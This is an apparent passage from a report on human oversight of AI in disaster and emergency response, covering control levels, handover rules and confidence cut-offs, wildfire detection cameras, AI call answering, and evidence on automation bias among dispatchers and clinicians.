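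SAPEA's account of the COVID-19 pandemic includes one case where the technology was unreliable and another where it worked but the authorities were wrong to publish its output in the form they did. In Poland and Ukraine, apps checked quarantine compliance by asking users for a selfie and their location. Ukraine's app allowed only 15 minutes to reply. Crashes and delays led to false automatic reports of violations, and officials then made in-person visits that the apps should have made unnecessary. The apps were too unreliable to act without a check. In South Korea, the authorities tracked carriers of the virus successfully, but they published location histories with each carrier's age, gender and ethnicity. Members of the public identified some of the carriers, who suffered mental and physical harm as a result.

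For an agency, the technical boundary is the set of conditions in which the system has passed its tests. The moral boundary is a list of permitted uses. The water-kit plan, for example, excluded evacuation orders. The concept does not specify who should set the moral boundary or which control level to use inside it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. This principle helps rule out approval in name only. A duty officer with ten seconds to decide, no second source of information and no power to refuse should not be listed in a plan as the approver.

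SAPEA says there appears to be no evidence yet on which control levels suit which uses in crisis management, although researchers have studied the question for weapons, automated vehicles and health care. Any assignment of levels, including the one at the end of this section, therefore relies on reasoning and on experience from other fields.

### Evidence that software can outperform people

If software is more accurate than the people checking it, requiring their approval may add errors. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) reports a large accuracy gap in the software's favour.

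Each scenario has five steps. In the first three, the decision-maker sees a tweet with a photograph and decides whether it is informative about a disaster, which kind of humanitarian need or effort it concerns, and whether it shows severe damage. In the fourth step, the decision-maker assesses damage in a satellite image, and in the fifth, damage in a drone image. At any step, the decision-maker can request different data for a small penalty.

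In the AI version, a classifier for each step gives every possible answer a confidence score. A second program uses those scores to pick an answer. It learned by trial and error, with a reward for each right answer and a larger penalty for each wrong one. The human respondents completed a tutorial, then saw the images and text on a website without any help from the classifiers.

| Decision-maker | Scenarios completed | Correct decisions |
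|---|---|---|
| Structured AI | 1,809 | 88% |
| 12 stakeholders in rescue or relief | 80 | 65.2% |
| 30 volunteers | 142 | 61.3% |
| 19 disaster victims | 199 | 65.8% |

The "decisions" are labels for images and text, and a decision counts as correct if it matches the label in the dataset. Participants did not have to send a crew, choose between two callers or deal with the consequences. Only 12 of the 61 respondents were stakeholders in rescue or relief operations, and those 12 completed 80 scenarios in total. The researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts.

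The comparison also favoured the AI in two ways. Its classifiers had trained on the same datasets, and all the drone images came from a single hurricane, so no disaster in the test was entirely new to it. It had also learned the datasets' conventions, some of which are odd. To simplify the task, the researchers counted minor damage as "major damage" in the satellite images but as "no damage" in the drone images, so a person could assess a building correctly and still choose the wrong label.

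Most of the AI's advantage came from the classifiers. Simply taking the answer with the highest score was correct 82% of the time, so the structured part of the system added six percentage points to a lead of about 19 over the respondents as a whole. Dcruz and colleagues also claim that the structure made accuracy 61% more stable, but they seem to have compared two different quantities. Their spread for the simple method (0.384) is exactly that of single right-or-wrong answers at 82% accuracy. The same calculation at 88% gives 0.325, which is about 15% smaller. They report 0.15 for the structured method, which is possible only for averages over several answers.

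Accuracy per step also overstates how often the AI would complete a whole scenario without a mistake. If errors are independent and equally likely at each step, a system that is right 88% of the time gets all five steps right in about 53% of scenarios. Dcruz and colleagues report perfect scores in 1,736 of the 1,809 scenarios, or 96%. That many perfect scores would put the average above 4 on their scale from −5 to +5, but they report an average of 1.4.

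Despite these faults, the study is a reasonable argument against making people approve every label. If respondents had overruled the AI whenever they disagreed with it, accuracy would have fallen from 88% to about 63%. That agrees with SAPEA's view that AI is good at narrow, repetitive sorting. The study does not support automatic evacuation orders, and Dcruz and colleagues call for safety mechanisms for irreversible decisions. They also did not test people who could see the AI's answers, as staff at most agencies would.

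### Levels for five decisions

The table applies the criteria to five common decisions. It assumes that each system has passed its tests and is working in familiar conditions.

| Decision | Control level | Reasons | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a crew to smoke that a fire camera has detected | Supervision with power to stop | Minutes matter, a crew can turn back, and a wasted trip usually costs little. | The nearest crew leaves after two minutes. |
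| Give search teams a damage map | Supervision with power to stop | There are too many labels to approve one by one. Teams will discover false alarms on arrival but not missed buildings, so a reviewer checks a sample of those marked undamaged and can withdraw the map. | Teams get the map with a note that nobody has checked it. |
| Set the priority of a call for an ambulance | Approval before action | A mistake can kill, and moving one caller up moves another down. The dispatcher is already on the line, so approval adds only seconds. | The call keeps its priority under the ordinary protocol. |
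| Order an evacuation | Approval before action | There are usually hours to decide. Leaving can itself cost lives, and some of those who bear the cost gain nothing. | The decision passes to a named deputy. |
| Allocate aid | Approval for the eligibility rule and every refusal. Automatic payment, reviewed afterwards, for people who meet the rule. | The rule trades some people's interests against others'. Once people have agreed on it, late payment often does more harm than an occasional wrong one. | Payments go ahead and refusals stay open. |

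Decisions about aid need a person at two levels because the hardest choice is which rule to use. SAPEA describes a study that compared two methods for ranking the communes of Burkina Faso by social vulnerability. Both methods used the same data, but many of the communes ranked most vulnerable by one were ranked least vulnerable by the other. There is no measurement of true vulnerability to show which is right. Whoever picks the method is deciding who gets help, so a software supplier should not make that choice.

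The other levels depend on circumstances that can change within an hour. If fog is setting off the cameras and only two crews are free, a wasted trip could leave a real fire unattended, so the dispatcher should approve each departure. If callers are queuing with no dispatcher on the line, approval could take minutes, so it may be safer to let software order the queue under supervision. A dam failure may leave no time for an official to sign an evacuation order, so it needs an automatic warning agreed in advance. The law can also restrict the choice, as the EU's AI Act does for emergency dispatch.

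Many organisations plan to loosen control as they gain experience. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study covering fields such as energy and defence, nearly all participants described approval as the current default, and many expected a move to supervision. One interviewee in the energy industry spoke of gradually releasing the human as confidence in the system grows.

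Confidence alone is a poor reason to loosen control. A period in which people must approve each alert before anyone responds can produce better evidence, if the agency follows up the alerts they rejected. Suppose a dispatcher cancels 40 of 200 camera alerts in a season, and later footage shows a real fire in 6 of them. Approval has avoided 34 wasted trips and delayed the response to six fires. Even ignoring the delay it adds to the other 160 alerts, approval is worth keeping only if a late response does less harm than about six wasted trips.

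## Writing the rule for handing a case to a person

Unless a person approves every output, an agency has to decide which cases to hand to a person. A handover is the transfer of a case or decision from an AI system to a named person or role, under a rule set in advance. If the whole rule is "staff will review uncertain cases", nobody knows who reviews them, how soon, or what happens when everyone is busy.

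### The parts of a handover rule

The invented rule below is for a district that uses AI damage labels to decide which buildings its crews visit.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | The model's confidence in a label is below 90%, or a crew's report contradicts the label. |
| Recipient | The duty image reviewer, or the deputy on the shift list. |
| Information | The photograph with its time and resolution, the address, the label and its confidence, and the reason for the handover. |
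| Time allowed | 15 minutes. |
| If nobody answers | The building goes on the crews' list as "unchecked", after those marked destroyed. |
| Return of control | The reviewer's label stands for that building. The system goes on labelling the others. |

Cases should go to a role that somebody fills on every shift, because a particular expert may be asleep. The reason for the handover affects what the reviewer does next. For example, the reviewer needs to get a better photograph if the first is blurred, or phone the crew if there is a contradiction. The time allowed for the review depends on how long the action can wait.

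The fifth part is easy to neglect. *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System* (Liu, Chu and Feng, 2026), a review of 198 studies, found inadequate fail-safe design and weak support for cooperation between people and automation. In the example, an unanswered case still reaches the crews. If it stayed in the reviewer's queue instead, the building would disappear from the crews' list.

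Returning control to the system is simple for a single building but harder when the whole system has stopped, for example after losing its images. Somebody should check that the fault is gone and review what the system missed. An unreliable connection could also cause control to switch back and forth repeatedly. The agency can prevent this by making the condition for returning control stricter than the one for handing over. For example, the system could hand over to a person after six minutes without images but regain control only after 30 minutes of uninterrupted images. ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international specification on controlling AI systems, covers such transfers.

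### Conditions that start a handover

Low confidence is the easiest condition to automate, because most detection and labelling models give each output a confidence score. Language models often need a substitute, such as asking the same question several times and counting how many answers agree. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, use this signal but warn that high agreement does not guarantee a correct answer.

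A confidence score is little help in unfamiliar conditions, since a model can give a high score to an image unlike any it was trained on. The agency needs a separate check that compares the inputs with the limits it found in testing. A minimum resolution, for example, would have ruled out CLARKE's images of Dekle Beach.

If two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, so disagreement justifies a handover even when both are confident. Agreement is weaker evidence that the models are right, especially if they learned from the same data. Reports from the field can also contradict a model, and the rule should state which ones count. A report from a crew standing outside the building should override the model's label at once, whereas an anonymous social media post might only start a review.

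Lost data is easy to overlook because a dead camera sends no smoke alerts, and neither does a working one when there is no smoke. The system should therefore send a regular signal and hand the case to a person if that signal stops. California's fire cameras complete a turn every two minutes, according to Government Technology's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911*, so a handover after three missed turns, or six minutes, would be reasonable there. Kuglitsch, Pelivan and colleagues (2024), in *Cultivating trust in AI for disaster management*, advise developers to tell users what connection a warning system needs, its alert threshold and how much uncertainty it can tolerate.

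A person can also ask for the handover. At a call centre in Salem, Oregon, the AI assistant Ava transfers callers who say "dispatcher" three times, as Norcross (2026) reports in *Have a non-emergency?*. Requiring three requests prevents transfers caused by one misheard word, but a frightened caller may give up after the first, so one clear request should be enough.

The remaining condition, severity above a limit, depends on the costs in the confidence rule.

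### Deriving the confidence cut-off

The usual confidence rule comes from Chow, who in 1957 studied classifiers that can decline to answer. In the general form given in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), a classifier should decline when the expected loss from its answer is at least as large as the loss from declining. In a handover, the loss from declining is the reviewer's time plus the expected loss from the reviewer's mistakes.

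Let p be the probability that the AI is right, E the cost of an error, R the cost of a review, and q the share of cases the reviewer gets wrong. The system should hand over when

(1 − p) × E > R + q × E

or, dividing by E and rearranging, when

p < 1 − q − R/E

Suppose a wrong damage label wastes 20 minutes of a crew's time, a review takes 1 minute, and reviewers are wrong 5% of the time. Reviewing a label then takes 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 minutes on average, including the time lost to reviewers' errors. Accepting a label with 90% confidence without review wastes 0.10 × 20 = 2 minutes on average. Cases below 90% should therefore go to a person. This calculation treats a minute of the reviewer's time as equal to a minute of the crew's.

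More serious errors raise the cut-off, but only up to a point. If a wrong label loses 2,000 minutes, the cut-off is still just under 95%, because above that level the AI is right more often than the reviewer. Sending severe cases to the same one-minute review would therefore do little good, so they should go to a better one. If a ten-minute review, including a call to someone on site, is wrong only 1% of the time, the cut-off rises to 98.5%. Accountability can also justify a severity limit that reserves a decision for a person, as in the choice of control level, but accuracy alone does not.

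### When there are more cases than reviewers can handle

Suppose the system labels 1,000 buildings and its confidence is below 90% for 250 of them. Reviewing those 250 would take 250 minutes, but the only reviewer has 120. The table uses invented numbers. It groups the 250 cases by confidence and shows the minutes saved by review, after subtracting the time the review takes and the time lost to the reviewer's errors.

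| Confidence | Cases | Average chance that the AI is right | Saved per review | Saved in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 60 | 60% | 6 | 360 |
| 70% to 80% | 60 | 75% | 3 | 180 |
| 80% to 90% | 130 | 85% | 1 | 130 |

If the cut-off stays at 90% and the reviewer takes cases as they arrive, 120 of the 250 are reviewed more or less at random, which saves about 320 minutes. Lowering the cut-off to 80% sends only the 120 least certain cases and saves 540 minutes. Most of the benefit comes from the first reviews. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes Chow's earlier finding that declining more cases reduces errors with diminishing returns.

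The agency could add staff instead. Reviewing the remaining 130 cases would take 130 minutes and save the crews 260 minutes, so it is worth borrowing a colleague to do it. Bringing someone in for an eight-hour shift would use 480 minutes of their time, which is more than the crews would save, so it is worthwhile only if that person has other useful work to do.

Saketos and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. The system should hand over a case when the expected loss from an AI error exceeds the loss from reviewing one more case, including the future delay it adds to the queue. The best cut-off therefore depends on the backlog. If each minute of waiting is equivalent to losing 0.2 crew-minutes, a case that joins behind ten others loses an extra 2 crew-minutes, and the cut-off falls from 90% to 80%. Behind 40 others, it falls to 50%. These figures exclude the delay to later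 cases, which would lower the cut-off further.

An agency can write such steps into its plan, but it should understand that the system will then hand over the smallest share of doubtful cases in the busiest hour of the disaster. When the queue is full, the system can hand over none, and every new case follows the rule for when nobody answers.

### Poor calibration

Like the cost-loss rule, the cut-off depends on good calibration. Suppose that in 300 of the other 750 cases, the model's confidence is 95% but only 80% of its labels are right. Errors would then lose an expected 4 minutes per label, while a review takes 2. Leaving these cases unreviewed loses a net 600 minutes, more than the reviewer saved on the 120 least certain cases. An underconfident model also wastes time, because it sends too many correct labels to review.

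*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors. They proposed a separate cut-off for each category, which makes sense for a damage map if the model is overconfident about "no damage" but not about "destroyed".

The scores only need to show whether a case falls above or below the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a cut-off of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. As with alert thresholds, an agency can therefore set the cut-off from its test results, at the score where about 90% of labels proved right, even if that score is 97%.

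If a handover rule sends reviewers only low-confidence cases, nobody discovers errors in the high-confidence ones. Saketos and colleagues show how a few lucky results can make a system stop handing over a whole group of cases, which cuts off the feedback that would correct it. Their algorithm uses the lowest accuracy that the evidence plausibly allows, so it hands over more cases at first. They tested it on mathematics and medical questions and assumed that experts are always right, so their results are weak evidence of how much it would save a disaster agency. An agency can get much of the benefit by reviewing every case at first, then continuing to check a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

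### Learning when the reviewer is likely to be right

The rule so far uses one error rate for all reviews, but a case that is hard for the model may also be hard for a person. Suppose a photograph shows a house after a flood, and the model's label has a 70% chance of being right. A reviewer using the same photograph would be right only 60% of the time because the damage is indoors. Handing the case over would lose 9 minutes on average (1 + 0.4 × 20), compared with 6 for accepting the label (0.3 × 20). The rule would still hand the case over if the reviewer's average error rate were 5%.

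Research on learning to defer, which developed from about 2018, addresses this problem by training a system to predict when the person will do better than the model. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the system hands over a case when the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be right. Training needs examples with both the correct answer and the reviewer's answer. Few agencies will have thousands of these, but they could ask reviewers to label 200 past buildings whose condition is known, and compare the error rates for floods, fires and wind.

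Reviewers' accuracy can also change during a shift. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. In the damage example, if the reviewer's error rate rose from 5% to 15%, the expected time lost per review, including time lost to the reviewer's errors, would be 4 minutes, and the cut-off would fall to 80%.

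Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks the reviewer's recent results and adjusts which cases it hands over. It was more accurate than ordinary learning to defer on three tasks, including one with chest X-rays, but the reviewers were simulated. The system also needs feedback on whether the reviewer was right, which can take weeks to get after a storm. Most agencies will find it simpler to replace a tired reviewer than to model how their accuracy changes.

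### Wildfire cameras in California

ALERTCalifornia is a network of about 1,300 cameras run by the University of California San Diego. CAL FIRE, the state's fire agency, has people confirm what its AI detects. The cameras record about 10 million images a day, as the radio station WBUR reports in *AI is watching for wildfires across the drought-stricken West* (2026). If the software wrongly detected smoke in one image in 100,000, it could raise 100 false alarms a day. In 2024, the cameras picked up between four and five real fires a day.

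The software first compares views from different cameras to verify the location, according to *The first five minutes* (Mori, 2026), published by Microsoft, which helps fund the network. The possible smoke then appears in a red box on screens at dispatch and intelligence centres, and a person uses other cameras, heat-detecting satellites and crews on the ground to work out where it is and whether it looks like a fire (KESQ, *How firefighters are leveraging artificial intelligence technology to detect wildfires*). Gulf News' *California turns to AI to help spot wildfires* reports that staff also watch recorded detections and mark each one right or wrong to train the software.

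At 2:33 one morning in July 2025, a camera alerted staff to a fire near Auburn that nobody had reported. Government Technology reports that the Grass Valley command centre verified the alert and sent engines, which put the fire out before it spread beyond 30 by 30 feet. However, CAL FIRE's Phillip SeLegue told Climate Central that staff start sending resources as soon as a detection arrives, before it is confirmed. The person confirming the fire is then supervising the dispatch more than approving it, which is sensible when a crew can turn back.

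In 2024 the cameras detected 1,668 (22%) of the 7,553 wildfires in CAL FIRE's area, including 636 before any emergency call. In 2025 they detected 915 fires before the public reported them, 44% more than the year before. CAL FIRE's *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion*, a list of achievements from 2019 to 2026, gives a total of 3,600 fires detected by the cameras, more than half of them before a 911 call. If that total uses the same definitions as the 2024 figures, the cameras beat callers to more than 60% of the fires they detected in the other years, compared with 38% in 2024. Either the cameras have become much faster relative to callers, or CAL FIRE has changed how it counts.

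No handover rule can catch fires that the cameras cannot see, such as those at the bottom of a canyon. In cities, residents often report a fire almost as soon as it starts. The 22% is therefore not the hit rate for fires the cameras could see. All of these figures also count fires rather than alerts. To judge the confirmation step, an agency would need to know how many alerts staff dismissed and how many of those were fires.

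Analysts at the company Pano AI confirm alerts before customers see them. In March 2026 they checked that a shape over an Arizona forest was not cloud or dust, then alerted the state forest service and an electric utility. Firefighters contained the fire before it grew past seven acres. *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026) reports that the company detected 725 US wildfires in 2025 and charges about $50,000 a year per camera, which includes the service of its round-the-clock centre. Its chief executive told WBUR that false alarms are the last thing crews need while fighting active fires. This arrangement spares dispatchers the work of checking alerts, but the contract should give the agency a log of the alerts that analysts dismissed, so that it can tell whether a week with few alerts was quiet or the analysts were too cautious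 about passing them on.

### AI that answers calls

Most call centres that use AI to answer the phone limit it to non-emergency lines. New Orleans also uses it on 911, under a narrow rule that Tyler (2026) describes in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*. The AI answers only if all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a reported crash. It asks whether the caller is calling about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. The AI tells callers who say "yes" that the city knows about the crash, and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have more information.

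The rule is well designed because most misunderstandings send the caller to a person. People also start answering calls again automatically once an operator is free. But callers sent to a person join a queue when every operator is busy. Someone having a heart attack 150 metres from the crash could also hear the recording and hang up, and Tyler warns that speech recognition may fail with strong accents. The 911 district calls the tool a success but gives no count of emergencies it delayed or lost.

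Arlington County in Virginia first used AI call sorting during a severe windstorm, when people were calling its non-emergency line about fallen trees and power cuts. Kane describes the steps in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* (public safety answering points, or emergency call centres). The system asks why the person is calling and compares the answer with a list of phrases. If it finds a match, it asks whether the call is about the storm. It transfers callers who say no to a call-taker and offers those who say yes a text message with a link for reporting the problem. Callers can opt out at several points.

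The county recorded 74,601 uses of these automated paths between May 2024 and February 2025. It also received 22,167 fewer administrative calls in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, but AI was not the only reason. A contractor had taken over reports of towed vehicles, which numbered 19,318 in 2022. At that rate, six months of those reports could account for more than two-fifths of the drop.

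In Salem, Ava transfers a call to a person at once if it detects a gunshot, and also when it cannot deal with the request. In its first month it handled 60.7% of calls to the lines on trial, against a target of 40%. A 911 centre director quoted in NTIA's *AI and NG 9-1-1 fact sheet* reports a smaller share, 2,920 of 9,635 calls (30.3%) in April 2024. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026) reports more than 35,000 calls handled within months in one county.

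These figures measure how much work the AI took over, not how often it was right. San Diego County's sheriff gets nearly 400,000 non-emergency calls a year. Suppose one in 500 is really an emergency and the AI fails to transfer one in 20 of those. It would mishandle about 40 emergencies a year without lowering the share of calls it handled. To find such errors, a centre could check whether people whose calls the AI closed rang 911 within the next hour, and listen to a random sample of the recordings.

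San Diego's system also shows why urgent calls need priority when they are transferred. The Coast News' *Artificial intelligence answering non-emergency sheriff's calls* lists the conditions for an immediate transfer: an emergency, a caller the system cannot understand, a need for translation, unusual activity, or a request outside its standard procedures. But Government Technology's *San Diego Sheriff Taps AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) describes a queue for callers whose request the AI cannot identify and for those who ask for a dispatcher. On one day in March, the average wait was 128 seconds, down from 211 on the same day a year earlier. A two-minute wait is acceptable for a question about a permit but not for a caller who cannot breathe. The rule should put suspected emergencies at the front of the queue, and staff should test this with practice calls.

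Dispatchers can help write these rules, since they know which calls sound routine but aren't. In Sparks, Nevada, dispatchers worked with the supplier on the transfer rules and tested them with calls for four months, according to Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*.

### The cost of passing on everything

Some devices hand over every case to a person. Phones and watches can call 911 when their sensors register a crash or a fall, without anyone confirming it. Chiaramonte (2026), in *Automation With Intelligence*, reports that one county received more than 200 crash notifications in less than a year, of which 10 were real emergencies, a false alarm ratio of 95%.

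By the cost-loss arithmetic, acting on all of them is worthwhile only if the loss from missing a real crash is more than 20 times the cost of each response. A two-minute call back to the phone easily meets that condition. Sending an ambulance might not, if another patient is waiting for it. The 911 centre should therefore call back first and treat silence as a reason to send help, because an injured driver may be unable to answer.

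This county's 200 notifications a year come to about four a week, too few to show that crash alerts alone overwhelm a 911 centre. The load grows when phones, cars and building alarms all pass on unchecked signals, leaving 911 staff to do the checking instead of the companies. Chiaramonte recommends having a trained operator confirm a crash before contacting 911, as some notification services already do, and using the AVS-01 standard to score alarms by the evidence for them, such as video or sound.

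Chiaramonte, a consultant who sits on the board of a group that promotes verified alarms, does not name the county. The article also gives no figure for real emergencies that operators wrongly filter out. A 911 centre should ask for that figure before it agrees to receive only confirmed alerts.

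## Keeping human review effective under pressure

Handing a case to a person makes the decision safer only if that person catches the AI's errors. A reviewer can accept a wrong output, the best-known form of automation bias, or reject a correct one. Recent experiments in emergency medicine suggest that trained staff reject good advice at least as often as they accept bad advice.

### Information and recommendations in trauma care

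Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six US hospital systems on 12 simulated cases of injured children. For each case, participants heard a spoken report of about 90 seconds and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery.

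Participants had no AI support in three cases. In three others, a display collected the findings during the report and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation on each treatment after the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made 3 of each participant's 12 recommendations wrong. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

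The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI. Information alone brought no significant improvement, but it was not significantly worse than information with recommendations, so the experiment doesn't settle which design is better. Most of the cases were borderline, and without AI participants were right only about 55% of the time.

The recommendations themselves changed few answers. Most final answers came before any recommendation appeared, when the two displays showed the same kind of information. Those early answers were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with information alone. A recommendation cannot improve an answer given before it appears, so chance or differences between the cases may explain part of the benefit.

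The clinicians ignored correct recommendations far more often than they followed wrong ones. When a correct recommendation contradicted a wrong answer, they switched to the right answer 15 times and kept the wrong one 51 times. When a wrong recommendation contradicted a right answer, they switched twice and kept their answer 29 times. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues that found the same pattern across many kinds of AI support.

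In both trauma care and disaster work, experts act within minutes on incomplete spoken reports, and some of their decisions cannot be undone. The results probably carry over best to a dispatcher or incident commander with one urgent case. They apply much less to an image reviewer in the ninth hour of a shift who still has 200 labels to check and won't soon learn which were wrong. An AI that errs a quarter of the time may also keep people more alert than one that errs 2% of the time.

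### Trials with dispatchers and forecasters

Two randomised trials have tested AI support for ambulance dispatchers at work. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) studied a model in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests for which they saw an alert and 90.5% of those for which the system withheld it, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had acted on every alert they saw, they would have recognised 22 more arrests.

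They had some reason not to, because 82% of the alerts were false. Acting on all alerts, including the suppressed ones, would have led to 1,519 more emergency responses and 54 more recognised arrests, or about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised. By the cost-loss arithmetic, that is worthwhile if missing an arrest does more harm than 28 unnecessary responses.

The newer trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), studied 1,245 situations in Sweden in which several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. In about half of them, chosen at random, the dispatchers' screen marked the patient a model rated at highest risk. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs measured later, in 68.3% of situations with the model and 62.5% without it,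 compared with 55.7% expected from choosing at random. The improvement with the model is only just significant, and the researchers note that a different random seed in their handling of missing data could make it non-significant.

Dispatchers followed the model 80.9% of the time. Following it every time would have raised their score to 72.2%. They overrode it in about 126 of 660 situations, and the overrides did harm an estimated 26 more times than they helped. The screen also showed whether the model's confidence was high or low. Dispatchers followed it about equally often in both cases, although it was right 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low. Displaying a confidence level does not by itself draw reviewers' attention to doubtful cases.

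The closest controlled experiment with forecasters dates from spring 2022. *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared groups that issued one-hour outlooks for tornadoes, hail and wind with and without AI guidance. Groups with the guidance produced better outlooks, but they were no more confident and reported looking at more products, so the AI did not reduce their workload. The experiment did not measure whether anyone noticed when the guidance was wrong.

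No published experiment seems to have measured how often emergency managers catch an AI system's errors. *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?* (Shams), a small review of 27 works, found that most were conceptual or relied on simulations, and that few examined when people should override a system. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) still calls for real-world evaluation before routine use in dispatch.

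### What the field exercises found

The US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) held three exercises with emergency managers and other public safety staff in Nashua, Boulder and Seattle in spring 2025. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Betzsold, Otte and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a way to evaluate emerging technologies. Participants watched demonstrations, then designed imaginary tools by choosing cards for what each tool could do and how people would control it. They did not use a working AI system on a simulated disaster. The exercises produced 13 designs and no data on errors.

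Participants in the exercises worried that overreliance on AI would remove human judgement, and that staff who sent automatically drafted alerts without checking them would damage public trust. They also warned that a risk assessment tool would lose its value if checking its output took too long. The most common reason for rejecting a tool was that staff would not know how to use it. Participants wanted regular training, repeated after major updates, and tools that staff use every day instead of only in emergencies. These requests are sensible, but the exercises cannot show whether meeting them would help staff catch more errors.

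### How time pressure affects review

Automation bias includes both accepting a system's wrong outputs and overlooking what it fails to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels presented as an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. Reviewers have less effort to spare when they are busy, so a form that takes one click to accept a label and five to change it will do the most harm at the height of a disaster.

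Time pressure can also make reviewers' errors more serious. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with the AI, they changed 38 correct judgements to wrong ones and 29 wrong ones to correct ones. The rate of correct judgements changed to wrong ones stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the errors appeared to become larger. The 7% understates the risk of following bad advice, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right.

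Expertise seems to protect people somewhat from automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was weak or absent in studies of experts doing tasks from their own work. Most of the stronger evidence of bias came from people doing unfamiliar tasks, many of them paid online workers. An agency should therefore worry more about volunteers it brings in to check damage maps than about its regular dispatchers.

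Many experiments count only the AI errors that people accept. One example is *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which tested West Point cadets and members of the public on identifying aircraft. In disaster work, the buildings or calls that the AI misses may matter more. Copenhagen's model was out of service for about a quarter of calls, and dispatchers could not tell when, so anyone who took the absence of an alert as reassurance would often have been relying on a system that was switched off.

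Situational awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Someone who only confirms alerts can lose it, because the software tracks the event for them. If the software then fails, they have to work out where the fire is and which crews are free while new calls arrive. Time pressure narrows what people consider even without AI. In the trauma experiment, participants gave about half of their first answers before hearing any physical examination results, and they later changed only 11% of all their first answers.

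Alarm fatigue is the habit of ignoring alerts after too many false ones. The Copenhagen results are consistent with it, although the trial did not report whether dispatchers paid less attention over time. Four out of five alerts were false, so a dispatcher who ignored them all would usually have been right. When callers are waiting, each false alert also takes time from another caller, so dispatchers are most tempted to dismiss alerts unread during the busiest hours.

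Loss of skill matters most when the AI stops working, which in a disaster may be when the power or network fails and the workload peaks. In the Swedish trial, the accuracy of decisions made without the model did not measurably change over nearly four years. This is limited evidence that dispatchers keep their skills, because the margin of error includes a fall of more than half in the odds of a correct choice. Dispatchers also saw the model's advice only a few times a week, and heavier use could have a different effect.

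### Who is qualified to review

Manzini and colleagues, who developed the damage-mapping system CLARKE, argue that oversight requires a data manager skilled in machine learning and is "not a casual glance at the output". The data manager has to notice when building outlines do not match the photographs, or when the landscape is too different from the training data. Emergency managers who later open the map usually have no contact with the data manager or the drone crew, and would not know about either problem. In the CURSE exercise, one of the developers served as data manager.

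Their argument is strongest for the decision whether to use a model in a new place. Many errors are visible to anyone who looks, such as the exercise map that showed most of a road network destroyed on an ordinary day. A machine-learning specialist may not know minor roof damage from major, and few local agencies could hire one anyway. A state agency or university could provide a specialist to approve or reject each map as a whole, while local staff trained in damage assessment check individual labels.

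Manzini and colleagues add that using CLARKE without human oversight may be a form of negligent misrepresentation, which broadly means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and that causes them loss. They reason that developers who don't correct emergency managers' expectations about accuracy may be liable for the harm. They cite a legal sourcebook, not a court ruling, and the law differs between jurisdictions, so an agency or supplier needs its own legal advice. If uncorrected expectations are the problem, a reviewer's approval is only part of the solution. The map should also state its error rates for each damage category and the uses nobody has tested it for.

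Reviewers worry about liability too. Clinicians in the trauma study feared legal consequences if they overrode a recommendation that stayed on record, and one junior doctor expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI than of following it. An agency should therefore state in writing that it will judge an override by the information available at the time. Otherwise, reviewers will be safer accepting the output even when overriding it would be better for the public.

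### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

Showing the evidence before the recommendation gives the reviewer something to compare it with. For a damage label, the screen would first show the photograph, its date and its resolution. The display that improved decisions in the trauma experiment used this order, but the experiment had no version with the recommendation first, so it cannot show that the order made the difference. Mastrianni and colleagues also describe a study by Swaroop and colleagues in which non-experts under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when the recommendation came first. Showing the evidence first is a reasonable default when the reviewer has minutes, but showing the recommendation first may be better when there are only seconds.

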